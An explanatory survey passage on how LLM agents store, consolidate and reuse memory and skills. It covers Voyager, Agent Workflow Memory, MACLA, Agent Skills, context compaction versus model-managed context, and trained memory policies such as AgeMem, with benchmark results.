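The harness can load some notes at the start of every session, so the agent gets them even when it wouldn't have searched for them. Notes are most valuable here, but mistakes also do the most harm, because they reach every session. These notes also use tokens each time. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less reliably than short ones. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. Much of the consolidation work is moving details out of this file and leaving links to them.

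ACE takes nearly the opposite approach. It puts its whole document into the prompt, arguing that models can find the relevant parts of a long text and that cutting detail does more harm than leaving it in. The two approaches may suit different work. ACE's agent repeats similar tasks with the same apps, so most of its lessons apply most of the time, whereas a general assistant has many notes that are irrelevant to the current task. Nobody has yet compared the two on the same tasks with the same model.

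### The table that lost facts

One of Anthropic's legal tasks shows how much the consolidating agents' work depends on what they know about their purpose. In a simulated purchase of a company, Claude had to write a brief from a set of contracts, and graders checked whether the brief got the contract terms right. Several agents with only basic instructions built the wiki at once, all writing to one shared table of terms. They overwrote each other's entries and left terms out. A brief written from this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts on the graders' list, or 72%.

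The contract terms were the most important thing in the wiki, but nobody had told the agents that. So Anthropic had Claude study the failures, propose changes to the wiki-building instructions, and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word instead of summarising them. Coverage then rose to 100%, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026).

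The perfect score slightly overstates how well the method works, because Claude revised the instructions after studying its failures on the same kind of brief. A fairer test would use the new instructions on a different set of contracts. But the changes are sensible and would probably help there too. They also resemble ACE's remedy for lost detail, since both stopped models from rewriting text that didn't need to change.

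## How does an agent build and reuse a library of skills?

A skill stores the steps for doing something, either as code the agent can run or as written instructions it can follow. With only a note that a lighter will heat a pot, the agent still has to work out each step of finding and using the lighter.

### How Voyager makes a skill

Minecraft sets its players no goal. They gather materials and make tools, and better tools let them gather harder materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, told their agent to discover as many different things as it could. It starts with a set of basic commands and an empty library. This is how it might learn to craft a stone shovel:

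1. GPT-4 proposes the task. It sees what the character is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks have succeeded or failed so far, and it has instructions not to choose anything too hard.
2. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a general suggestion for doing the task. The harness turns this and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding, and loads the five stored programs whose descriptions are closest.
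3. GPT-4 reads those programs and the basic commands, and writes a new program. The prompt asks for code that later programs can reuse.
4. The harness runs the program in the game and collects any messages from the game and any errors in the code.
5. A second GPT-4 call looks at the task and the character's state and judges whether the program worked. If it didn't, this call also suggests what to change, and the agent goes back to step 3.
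6. Once the judge is satisfied, GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the harness stores the program under the description's embedding.

If the agent is still stuck after four rounds of writing code, it moves on to another task and may come back to the unfinished one later.

In the paper's shovel example, the program tried to make sticks for the handle and the game returned the error "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 added lines that check for planks and chop wood if there are too few, so the saved program works from more starting points than the first draft did. In another example, the program tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in the game. After seeing the error message, GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe.

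### Voyager against other agents

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with versions of ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a tool that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them. Each agent had 160 rounds of prompting. Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the others, and travelled 2.3 times as far. It made a wooden tool after 6 rounds on average and AutoGPT after 92, which is the basis for the paper's figure of "up to 15.3 times faster". The ratio was 8.5 for stone tools and 6.4 for iron. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one run out of three, and ReAct and Reflexion never made any tools.

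These figures compare whole agents, so they don't measure the library's effect on its own. AutoGPT also lacked Voyager's separate judge and way of choosing tasks. The Voyager researchers had to adapt all three rivals, which were built for text tasks, to Minecraft.

### Voyager without its library

To see what the library contributed, Wang and colleagues ran Voyager with everything else in place. These are the average numbers of prompting rounds each agent needed:

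| First tool of each kind | AutoGPT | Voyager without library | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 92 | 7 | 6 |
| Stone | 94 | 9 | 11 |
| Iron | 135 | 29 | 21 |
| Diamond | Never | Never | 102 (one run of three) |

The library explains almost none of the 15-fold difference. Without it, Voyager made a wooden tool one round later and a stone tool two rounds sooner. The library seems to matter more for later goals, which build on earlier ones. The version without a library took eight more rounds to reach iron, and its count of new items levelled off late in the run. With only three runs per version, the eight-round gap could be due to chance.

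Other parts of the agent mattered. The number of items fell by 93% when tasks came in random order, and by 73% when Wang and colleagues removed the judge.

The library helped more clearly in a new world. The researchers emptied the character's inventory, moved it to a fresh map and set four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts and took 18 to 21 rounds on average, depending on the task. Without the library it succeeded in 11 but took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library, so the programs were of some use to an agent that hadn't written them.

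### What code offers and what it costs

An agent that has a working program for making shovels can make another one with a single line of code. If it has only a note about shovels, it may need a model call for almost every step, and could go wrong at any of them. Programs can also call other programs, so a program for a harder tool can reuse the one that makes sticks. The harness can test a program by running it, which it can't do with a note such as "Check for a lighter before giving up on the stove".

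But code adapts less well than written instructions. A model that reads "use a lighter" will look in the next room if there isn't one on the table, while a program that opens the left-hand drawer will fail if the lighter isn't there. Code also needs somewhere to run and a capable model to write it. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did, though the need for a capable model is less of an obstacle with current models.

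The test also depends on the judge's accuracy. Voyager's judge sometimes failed to recognise that a character carrying spider string had beaten a spider, and a mistake like that throws away a good program. Accepting a broken program is worse, because it goes into the library, where later programs may call it. An agent that runs its own code can also do more damage than one that only reads its own notes.

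### Workflows from web tasks

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) present an agent that works on websites and saves workflows, which are something between a note and a program. Each workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps. Each step describes the page, gives the reasoning and ends with an action written as code. The model reads the workflow as a worked example and then writes its own actions.

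The prompt for extracting workflows instructs the model to pick out sub-tasks that come up often and replace specific values with placeholders, which makes the workflows easier to reuse. For the task "Buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver to my address", the model might save only the product search, with "dry cat food" replaced by "{product-name}".

After each task, another model call judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, the model extracts workflows from the attempt, and the harness puts them in the prompt for later tasks on the same website. Each site's collection is small, so the agent doesn't need to search it. New workflows can build on old ones. On a map site, the agent first saved "Find a place by its name" and later used those steps as the start of "get the zip code of a place".

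With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark with five websites. The best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%, and an agent with 14 expert-written workflows completed 33.0%. WebArena makes many tasks from the same templates, so a workflow could raise the score just because a near-copy of its task came up later. When Wang and colleagues kept only one task from each template, the agent still completed 33.2%, compared with 20.5% for an earlier agent with the same view of each page.

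These gains may not carry over to newer models. *Evo-Harness* (2026) tried Agent Workflow Memory with Claude Opus 4.6 on five benchmarks, and it did not beat the same model with no memory on any of them. On the web benchmark WebArena-Infinity, the model scored 70.0% with workflows and 72.5% without. The gaps are small, so the workflows probably made little difference. A current model can already search for a product, so a stored routine for doing it only adds text to process. Skills could still help the same model, since *Evo-Harness*'s own method of turning experience into skills raised its score on command-line tasks from 62.9% to 73.0%.

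### Keeping count of what works

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) describes MACLA, an agent that, unlike Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory, records how well a skill does after saving it. MACLA uses Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and keeps everything it learns in an external store of procedures, without changing the model's weights.

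The model splits each past attempt into sub-tasks and writes a procedure for each one. A procedure has a goal, the conditions that must hold beforehand, a sequence of actions, and what should be true afterwards. If a new procedure's embedding is very close to that of an existing one, the harness merges the two. This turned 2,851 practice attempts in the household game ALFWorld into 187 procedures.

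Each procedure also has two counts, $\alpha$ for successes and $\beta$ for failures, so its estimated success rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. To choose a procedure, the harness calculates

$$\text{utility} = \text{Rel}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\cdot R_{\max} \;-\; \text{Risk}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\cdot C_{\text{fail}} \;+\; \lambda H$$

Rel is the cosine similarity between the current situation and the procedure, and $R_{\max}$ is the reward for success. Risk is the share of the procedure's past failures that happened in similar situations, and the penalty for a failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$, is 0.5. $H$ is the entropy of the estimated success rate, which is higher when the estimate is less certain. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, the entropy term gives procedures with little track record a small advantage, so the agent tries them.

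Here is an invented example with a reward of 1, in which the agent has to heat a pot in a kitchen where the stove is broken:

| | Heat with the stove | Heat with a lighter |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 18 and 2 | 3 and 1 |
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Risk | 1 (both failures were with broken stoves) | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.54 |
| Expected cost of failure | 1 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0 |
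| Uncertainty term | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Utility | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The agent picks the stove, although the stove procedure has failed in every kitchen like this one. Its good record elsewhere outweighs those failures.

MACLA has another mechanism that can fix this. Once a procedure has succeeded at least three times and failed at least three times, the model compares the situations where it worked with those where it didn't, and edits the procedure. After a third failure, it might add the condition that the stove must work. The harness checks a procedure's conditions before running it, and if they don't hold, the model chooses the next action itself. CLIN's lesson about boiling things on the stove lacked such a condition.

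MACLA completed 90.3% of ALFWorld tasks in settings it hadn't practised in, compared with 74.7% for the best method that trained the weights of the same model. Training the weights scored slightly higher on WebShop (71.3 to 70.2) and on writing database queries (61.3 to 59.3), but it took 44.8 hours on a graphics processor, while building MACLA's memory took 56 seconds.

Forouzandeh and colleagues found that procedures for database queries were harder to reuse, because a query that names one database's columns is no use in another. MACLA reused its procedures 51% of the time on database queries, compared with 78% in familiar ALFWorld settings.

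Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 64.1% to 90.3% when the store's capacity increased from 25 procedures to 200. At 300, it fell by 0.2 points, which is less than one task. When the store is full, the harness removes the procedures with the lowest scores. Half of each score depends on the procedure's success rate, and the rest on how often and how recently the agent used it.

### Skills as folders of instructions

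Anthropic introduced a simpler format, Agent Skills, in October 2025. A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which has a short description at the top and instructions in plain language below it. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent loads it in stages:

| When | What goes into the context window |
|---|---|
| At the start | The short description of every skill |
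| When a task seems to match a description | The full instructions of that skill |
| When the instructions call for it | A reference document, or the output of a script |

Staged loading saves a lot of space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that the median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, so 100 files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens. If each description takes 50 tokens, 100 descriptions and one full set of instructions would take up 6,200 tokens.

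The drawback is that the model has to decide which skill to open from a line or two of description. CLIN also picks from a list, but it can read each lesson in full. A good skill with a vague description may never get used.

The format spread quickly. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and later about two million, including copies that appear in more than one source. One reason may be that a folder of text can move between agents. In *Build once, run on any agent*, a guide on GitHub's blog, Griffiths (2026) notes that teams can review and reuse skill files, while the tools and permissions stay with each host. A skill that relies on a particular program therefore works only if the new agent has that program and is allowed to run it.

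### Do human-written skills help?

SkillsBench gives agents 87 tasks from eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and natural science, and checks the results with automatic tests. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist between one and four hours. The agents attempt each task three times without skills and three times with human-written skills. The instructions never name the skills, so the agents have to find them. Li and colleagues rejected any skill that gave away the answer to its task.

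Skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7), probably because models have already learned more about programming and maths in training. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also found that some of SkillsBench's skills taught agents things they could already do, and had to rework them.

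The average gain probably overstates what a typical skill does. Li and colleagues dropped candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference, which removes many of the cases where a skill is useless. They also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length as a control, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from the added length.

Tasks with fewer or shorter skills generally improved more. Tasks with one to three skills improved by 18 or 19 points, and tasks with four or more by 10.1. Gains were 19.0 points with compact skills, 21.5 with standard-length skills and 0.7 with the most comprehensive ones. These comparisons are between different tasks, and a task that needs a long manual may just be harder, but they are a good reason to be selective about what to write down.

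Skills made the agents worse on 13 of the 87 tasks, though by no more than 7.4 points. In some of these cases, the skill prescribed a heavier method than the task needed or replaced a better method the agent would have used. In others, it sent the agent to a tool the agent couldn't debug. Li and colleagues attribute all of these cases to skills that present one correct procedure without specifying when it applies or what simpler method would be enough.

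### Do agents write good skills for themselves?

SkillsBench also asked three of the agents to write their own skills before attempting each task. These are the percentages of tasks they completed:

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

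All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, spent effort writing skills when it needed that effort for the task, or followed wrong instructions that were stated confidently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a much smaller loss of 1.3 points, but that figure comes from the benchmark's first version, which tested fewer agents.

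In this test, the agents wrote their skills before trying the task, so the skills could contain only what the model already knew. Voyager, by contrast, saves a program only after it has run. An agent can often do much better when it writes skills from experience and something checks the result.

In Microsoft's *SkillOpt*, a separate model reads scored attempts at a set of tasks and proposes small additions, deletions or replacements in a single skill document. The harness keeps an edit only if it raises the score on tasks the model didn't learn from. The paper reports that, with GPT-5.5, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 82.3, and the score on one that tests spreadsheet work rose from 41.8 to 80.7. The skills matched or beat human-written ones in every setting tested.

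A model can write a good skill, but SkillOpt needs a set of tasks that can be scored reliably, and many companies don't have one.

### Learning skills from ordinary use

*Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues, November 2026) describes a Microsoft system that learns skills from records of an agent's normal work. In the paper's example, a customer wanted to cancel a $33 order four hours after placing it. The shop charges a $5 cancellation fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28, but the agent promised the full amount. No error appeared in the logs, and the agent made the same mistake with other customers that week.

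The Skill Optimization system labels each record as acceptable or in need of improvement, and a model writes a lesson from it. The lesson must quote the record. The harness deletes any quote that isn't in the record, then any lesson left without a quote. This catches invented evidence, but a model can still draw the wrong lesson from a real quote.

ExpeL could compare a failure with a success at the same task. Because two customers rarely ask exactly the same question, this system instead compares each record with others from the same batch that had the opposite outcome. A planning model then decides which skills to change or create. In the refund example, the lesson became a section of a skill for handling cancellation requests.

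If the company has an evaluator, the system tests the new skill on records it didn't learn from. It also runs a security scan and saves each version permanently. A developer then decides whether the agent should use the skill, and can go back to the old version.

On Microsoft's internal benchmarks, the skills raised agents' scores by an average of 9.2 points, and by as much as 19.9 points on questions that were new to the agents. When there was no evaluator, the system wrote its own scoring guide, which pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs. Microsoft was testing its own product on tasks it chose. In a smaller project at MIT Sloan and Microsoft, Kang and Mikolajczyk had an agent write skills from its own transcripts of employees' support requests. On 24 difficult requests it hadn't learned from, its success rate rose from 32.5% to as much as 59.2%.

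### What happens as the library grows

A growing library gives the agent more options, including more wrong ones. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this makes agents worse at tasks they could already do. The benchmark adds tools, skills or specialist agents in three to six stages, starting with the most widely useful. At each stage, a fresh copy of the agent attempts the new tasks and all the earlier ones. The model stays the same, and everything the earlier tasks need is still available.

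Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills, and 46.4% with more specialist agents for a lead agent to direct. The exact sizes are uncertain, since the project's web page, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, gives the largest fall as 34.7%, also for specialist agents.

The overall success rates look less worrying. One agent completed 26.0% of 454 office tasks with only the tools each task needed and 30.2% with every tool released so far, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the full set. Another agent, tested with skills, completed 18.9% of 148 tasks under both conditions. These results are consistent with the falls, because a large collection can help on average even if some tasks that used to work stop working. Some of the falls also rest on very few tasks. On one set of 68 tasks in the skills test, the agent solved only five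 or six, so solving one fewer would be a fall of nearly a fifth.

The result for skills also has a simpler explanation: the agent in that test used GPT-5, which opened almost none of the available skills, so their number hardly mattered. The test therefore shows little about how a growing library affects an agent that reads its skills. When each task came with only the skills it needed, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 opened 82% of them, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 opened 15%.

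GPT-5 could learn to use the skills. Ke and colleagues evolved its prompt with GEPA on tasks that came with only the relevant skills. GPT-5 then opened 31% of the skills, and its success rate rose from 18.9% to 23.0% even with the full library available.

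## Who decides when to read, write and discard: fixed rules, the model or a trained policy?

For each memory operation, designers can write a fixed rule into the harness, give the model tools and let it decide when to use them, or train a model to use those tools well. In a test that let GPT-5 decide whether to open its skills, it left most of them unopened. The harness could instead have loaded the closest skills automatically, as Voyager's does, or the developers could have trained the model to open them.

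The choice matters most when a task outgrows the context window, because the agent must then discard some of the history. In an invented example, an agent with a 100,000-token context window is booking a four-day trip for a team of eight. At step 12, one traveller, Priya, mentions that she is allergic to peanuts. The agent then reads dozens of pages about flights and hotels. By step 90 the history has reached 80,000 tokens, and at step 140 the agent has to order a group dinner.

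### Fixed rules

Under a fixed rule, the harness performs an operation whenever a set condition is met, whatever the model is doing. The usual rule for a full context window triggers compaction, in which a model writes a summary to replace the older turns. Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) use a typical version in tests at NVIDIA, described in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*. Once the history fills 80% of the context limit, the harness summarises everything except the original instructions and the ten latest events.

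In the example, this rule takes effect at step 90. The summary will almost certainly keep the dates, the budget and the bookings so far. It may well omit the allergy, which was mentioned at step 12 and has no bearing on flights and hotels. If it does, the agent orders chicken satay with peanut sauce for everyone fifty steps later.

Each later summary builds on the previous one, so a detail that one summary omits stays lost unless the agent goes back to the original conversation. The same happens with a notes file that a model keeps rewriting.

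*Preview-Guided Memory* (2026) reports how well MemAgent, which reads a long text in pieces and rewrites a short memory after each one, keeps the facts needed to answer a question. Its final memory held 67% of those facts intact for texts of 28,000 tokens and 60% for texts of 896,000 tokens. Since the share fell so little when the text was 32 times as long, MemAgent probably never wrote down most of the missing facts and lost fewer of them in later rewrites. One version of the paper's own method kept between 83% and 88% at every length, so better note-taking can avoid much of the loss.

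A summary can also make a guess look like a fact. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of a coding agent, notes that a summary is a new text in a different voice, which can change what seems settled. For example, "The hotel should have a lift, I'll check" might become "The hotel has a lift". What the harness tells the model afterwards therefore matters. The coding agent Pi tells it only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Claude Code also tells it that the summary may be out of date and where to find the full transcript.

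Some harnesses skip the summary. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules by playing. ARC Prize (2026), which runs a competition on these games, describes the winners of its first milestone prizes of the year. The Duck, in first place, repeatedly removes its oldest messages, keeping only the system prompt and recent history. Reki, in second, refreshes a memory of its own reflections about every ten steps. The Duck's rule requires no extra computation and lets a game go on indefinitely, but it would certainly lose the allergy.

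Other rules set when old notes expire. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), notes that the model writes after reading an outside document are labeled untrusted and expire after 20 sessions, which limits how long a bad note can do harm. But age is a poor guide to usefulness, since an agent may need to know about an allergy only once a year.

Reading can follow a rule too, as when the harness fetches the top few entries at every turn. *Continual-ARC* (2026) shows how much can depend on that rule. It gave GLM-5.3 Flash 200 puzzles drawn from 25 tasks, so most puzzles belonged to a task the model had already met. At the start of each puzzle, the harness listed up to six stored notes, which it chose before showing the model the task. The store held a note on the right task for 154 puzzles, but the list included that note for only 40. The model solved all 40 of those puzzles, using 10.6% of its budget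 on average. It solved 108 of the other 114, using 23.7%. The 40 may have been easier puzzles, so the list may not explain the whole gap. The model could also search the store itself, but it did so for only 43 of the 154 puzzles.

### The model decides through tool calls

In 2023, Packer and colleagues introduced MemGPT, an early system of this kind. They borrowed the idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk so that programs can use more data than fits in fast memory. In MemGPT, the context window contains fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. Two larger stores are outside the window, one for the complete message history and one for documents and longer notes. The model moves text in and out of the window by calling functions.

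When the prompt reaches a set share of the window, such as 70%, the harness adds a warning that space is running out, and the model can choose what to save. If the window still fills up, the harness removes the oldest messages and merges them into a running summary. The originals stay in the message history, where the model can search for them.

In the example, the warning comes some steps before compaction would have occurred, and the model can copy Priya's allergy into its editable notes. If it doesn't, it can still find the remark by searching for "allergy" before it orders the dinner, but only if it decides to search.

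Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a more recent design. The model gets six commands for working with files in one directory: view, create, delete, rename, replace text and insert a line. The developer's application carries out the commands, so the developer controls where the files are and can read them. The model chooses what to write, but whenever the tool is on, the prompt includes an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else and a warning that the context window "might be reset at any moment".

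For software projects that take several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading both, and marks a feature as complete only after testing that it works. Anthropic also suggests that developers clear out files that nobody has opened for a long time, which is another example of expiry by age.

Anthropic pairs the tool with context editing, a fixed rule that removes old tool calls and their results when the window is nearly full. Unlike compaction, this leaves the rest of the conversation word for word. It would remove the pages of hotel listings, which the agent could fetch again if needed. It would also remove Priya's remark if the agent had read it in an email, because emails arrive as tool results, but not if she had made it in the chat.

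Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information, and that context editing and the memory tool together improved it by 39%. If these are relative gains, adding the memory tool improved on context editing by about 8% ($1.39/1.29 \approx 1.08$), so most of the gain came from context editing, which follows a fixed rule. Anthropic gave neither the baseline score nor the number of tasks, so we can't tell how many more tasks the agents completed or how much of the difference was due to chance. It also gave no result for the memory tool alone. In a separate web search test with 100 turns, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up.

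### The same tasks under a rule and under the model's control

Devoto and colleagues gave four models the same tasks under both kinds of control. When the model decides, it can replace any stretch of its history with its own summary and later fetch the originals from an archive. It sees how full the context is, is told to consider compacting only once the context is at least 85% full, and gets a warning near the limit.

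In one test, the agent had to answer 90 questions about US federal receipts and spending by searching a large set of documents. With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% correctly when the harness compacted the context by a fixed rule and 56% when the model managed the context itself. This is possibly because the rule always keeps the ten latest events, even if several are long documents, while the model can condense those too. The model's advantage shrank as the limit grew. It was also much smaller on a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, probably because they need less context.

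The other models gained less. At the same limit, Kimi K3 scored 43% when it decided for itself and 41% under the rule, though it processed 41% fewer input tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 compacted in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the others. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it mostly responded to the warning by giving its answer instead of making room and continuing to work. At small limits it did worse than the fixed rule.

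The wording of the instructions also affects when a model compacts. Without the advice to wait until 85%, Kimi first compacted at 29% of a 128,000-token limit instead of 84%, and Opus at 16%. Devoto and colleagues call this tendency to compact early "context anxiety". At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the advice than under the fixed rule, probably because they condensed text they had room to keep.

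With 90 questions, these small differences between models could be chance. Devoto and colleagues also shrank the window to imitate longer tasks, which may not reproduce every problem that arises in a really long one. But the gain for GPT-6.1 Sol is large, and these models had all the tools and advice they needed, so the results suggest that developers should test each new model before letting it manage its own context.

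### Keeping confirmed rules and scripts in files

ARC-AGI-3 suits this kind of control because an agent learns a game's rules over many moves and needs them long after the first moves have left the context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for the 2026 competition that runs an open model without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game with short batches of moves, then records confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts in files that carry over from one window to the next. The list of ruled-out guesses can stop the agent from retrying ideas that have already failed.

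The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. The files alone don't explain this score. Frieder attributes it to a combination of many choices, including ways of fitting a large model onto the hardware. One of the selected entries also switched after six hours to weights trained by reinforcement learning.

A heading such as "confirmed" is only as reliable as the check behind it. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026), in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, describe one of their earlier agents, which kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. The agent had inferred from a bar on the screen that the player had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and treated it as true from then on.

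In their newer version, the harness saves every move and board to a log outside the context window, and the agent writes most of what it learns as scripts. A script can predict the next board, so the agent can test the rule it encodes against the log. The best of seven runs used Claude Opus 5 and cleared all 183 levels. The runs used different models and prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the scripts.

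The agents could also discard scripts safely because the log still held everything they needed to write new ones. Across the seven runs, they abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a change of level, mostly because each script contained details of one level, such as the size of the board.

A dedicated memory system can work better than plain text files. In NVIDIA's *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with a dedicated memory system and 38.4% with text files, though each version played each of the 25 games only once.

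Notes also don't capture everything a model has worked out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and cost $26,000 when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% and cost $19,000 when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning between calls and used compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol after the same two changes. Neither comparison separates the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of compaction. The higher-scoring setup is also harder to inspect, because people can read a model's notes but not its preserved reasoning.

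### Training a model to manage its memory

A model may save notes badly because its training never rewarded it for saving them well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Memory is hard to train this way because the reward comes late. Saving a note about Priya's allergy at step 12 brings no benefit until step 140, and the agent makes more than a hundred other choices in between.

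Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, present a method called AgeMem, in which one model learns to use six tools:

| Tool | What it changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Long-term memory | Saves a new entry |
| Update | Long-term memory | Replaces the text of an entry |
| Delete | Long-term memory | Removes an entry |
| Retrieve | Context | Copies in the entries whose embeddings are closest to a query |
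| Summary | Context | Replaces a run of messages with a summary |
| Filter | Context | Removes messages that resemble a description of unwanted content |

Each practice run has three stages. First, the model has a casual conversation containing facts needed to answer a later question, and it can save them to long-term memory. The harness then clears the context but keeps the long-term memory, and sends plausible but irrelevant messages for the model to filter out or summarise. Finally, the model gets the question and has to rely on what it saved, because the original conversation is no longer in its context.

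To pass the reward back to the early steps, Yu and colleagues have the model attempt each question several times and compare the attempts. If attempt $k$ earns a total reward of $R_k$, its advantage is

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every step in the attempt gets the same advantage, including the first note. Training makes the steps with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Here is an invented set of four attempts at the trip:

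| What the agent did with the allergy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Saved it and looked it up before ordering | 0.9 | +1.30 |
| Saved it among several useless notes, and looked it up | 0.7 | +0.65 |
| Never saved it | 0.2 | −0.97 |
| Saved it but never looked it up | 0.2 | −0.97 |

Saving the allergy was the right choice in three attempts, but training discourages it in the last one because that attempt failed for another reason. Training also encourages the useless notes in the second attempt. With enough attempts these errors should mostly cancel out, because attempts that save the allergy succeed more often than attempts that don't. But the method needs many attempts to learn what a person could see from one.

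The reward has several parts:

$$R = w_{\text{task}} R_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{context}} R_{\text{context}} + w_{\text{memory}} R_{\text{memory}} + P$$

For $R_{\text{task}}$, another model judges the final answer. $R_{\text{context}}$ rewards keeping the context short, summarising or filtering it before the window overflows, and retaining the key terms of the question. $R_{\text{memory}}$ rewards saving useful entries, updating or deleting at least one, and retrieving relevant ones. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts, and $P$ is a penalty for overflowing the window or taking too many turns. On HotpotQA, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on the full reward scored 0.544, and one rewarded only for its answers scored 0.509.

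Yu and colleagues trained two small models on HotpotQA alone and tested them on that and four other benchmarks: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a set of planning problems and BabyAI, a simple navigation game. These are the average scores:

| Memory system | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.05 | 43.97 |
| Mem0 | 37.14 | 44.70 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 36.78 | 45.74 |
| AgeMem's tools, without training | 33.43 | 45.59 |
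| AgeMem's tools, with training | 41.96 | 54.31 |

The untrained 7B model did worse with AgeMem's tools than with Mem0's fixed routine, but training reversed the result. A weak model can therefore be better off with a fixed rule than with control over its own memory. Training on trivia questions also helped in quite different settings. In ALFWorld, for example, it raised the 4B model's success rate from 38.0% to 49.0%.

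The comparison somewhat favours AgeMem, because the models running the rival systems had no such training. Some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions and calling tools rather than from better memory. The tests also provide little evidence of how the models perform with a full context window. On HotpotQA, the trained models' prompts averaged only about 2,100 to 2,200 tokens. Learning to summarise and filter made these prompts 3% to 5% shorter than those of a version that relied on retrieval.

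Two systems from 2025 trained less of the process. Memory-R1, by Yan and colleagues, trains a model to decide, for each new fact, whether to add, update or delete an entry or do nothing. Mem0 gives the same choices to a model without this training. Memory-R1 also trains a model to pick the useful entries from search results before answering. MEM1 keeps its memory in the context, with no separate store. After each step, the model rewrites a compact account of everything so far and the harness discards the rest, so the context stays about the same size however long the task runs.

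| System | What the model learns | Where the allergy has to be at step 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1 | To edit the store and choose among search results | In the store, where a fixed search has to find it |
| MEM1 | To rewrite one compact account at every step | In the account, if every rewrite since step 12 kept it |
| AgeMem | To edit the store, search it and tidy the context | In the store, if the model saved it and now searches for it |

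MEM1 is the simplest to run, but its design gives the agent no way to recover a detail lost in a bad rewrite. AgeMem's agent has more ways to recover lost details, but it also has to make more decisions and so has more chances to make a mistake.

### Cost, predictability and inspection

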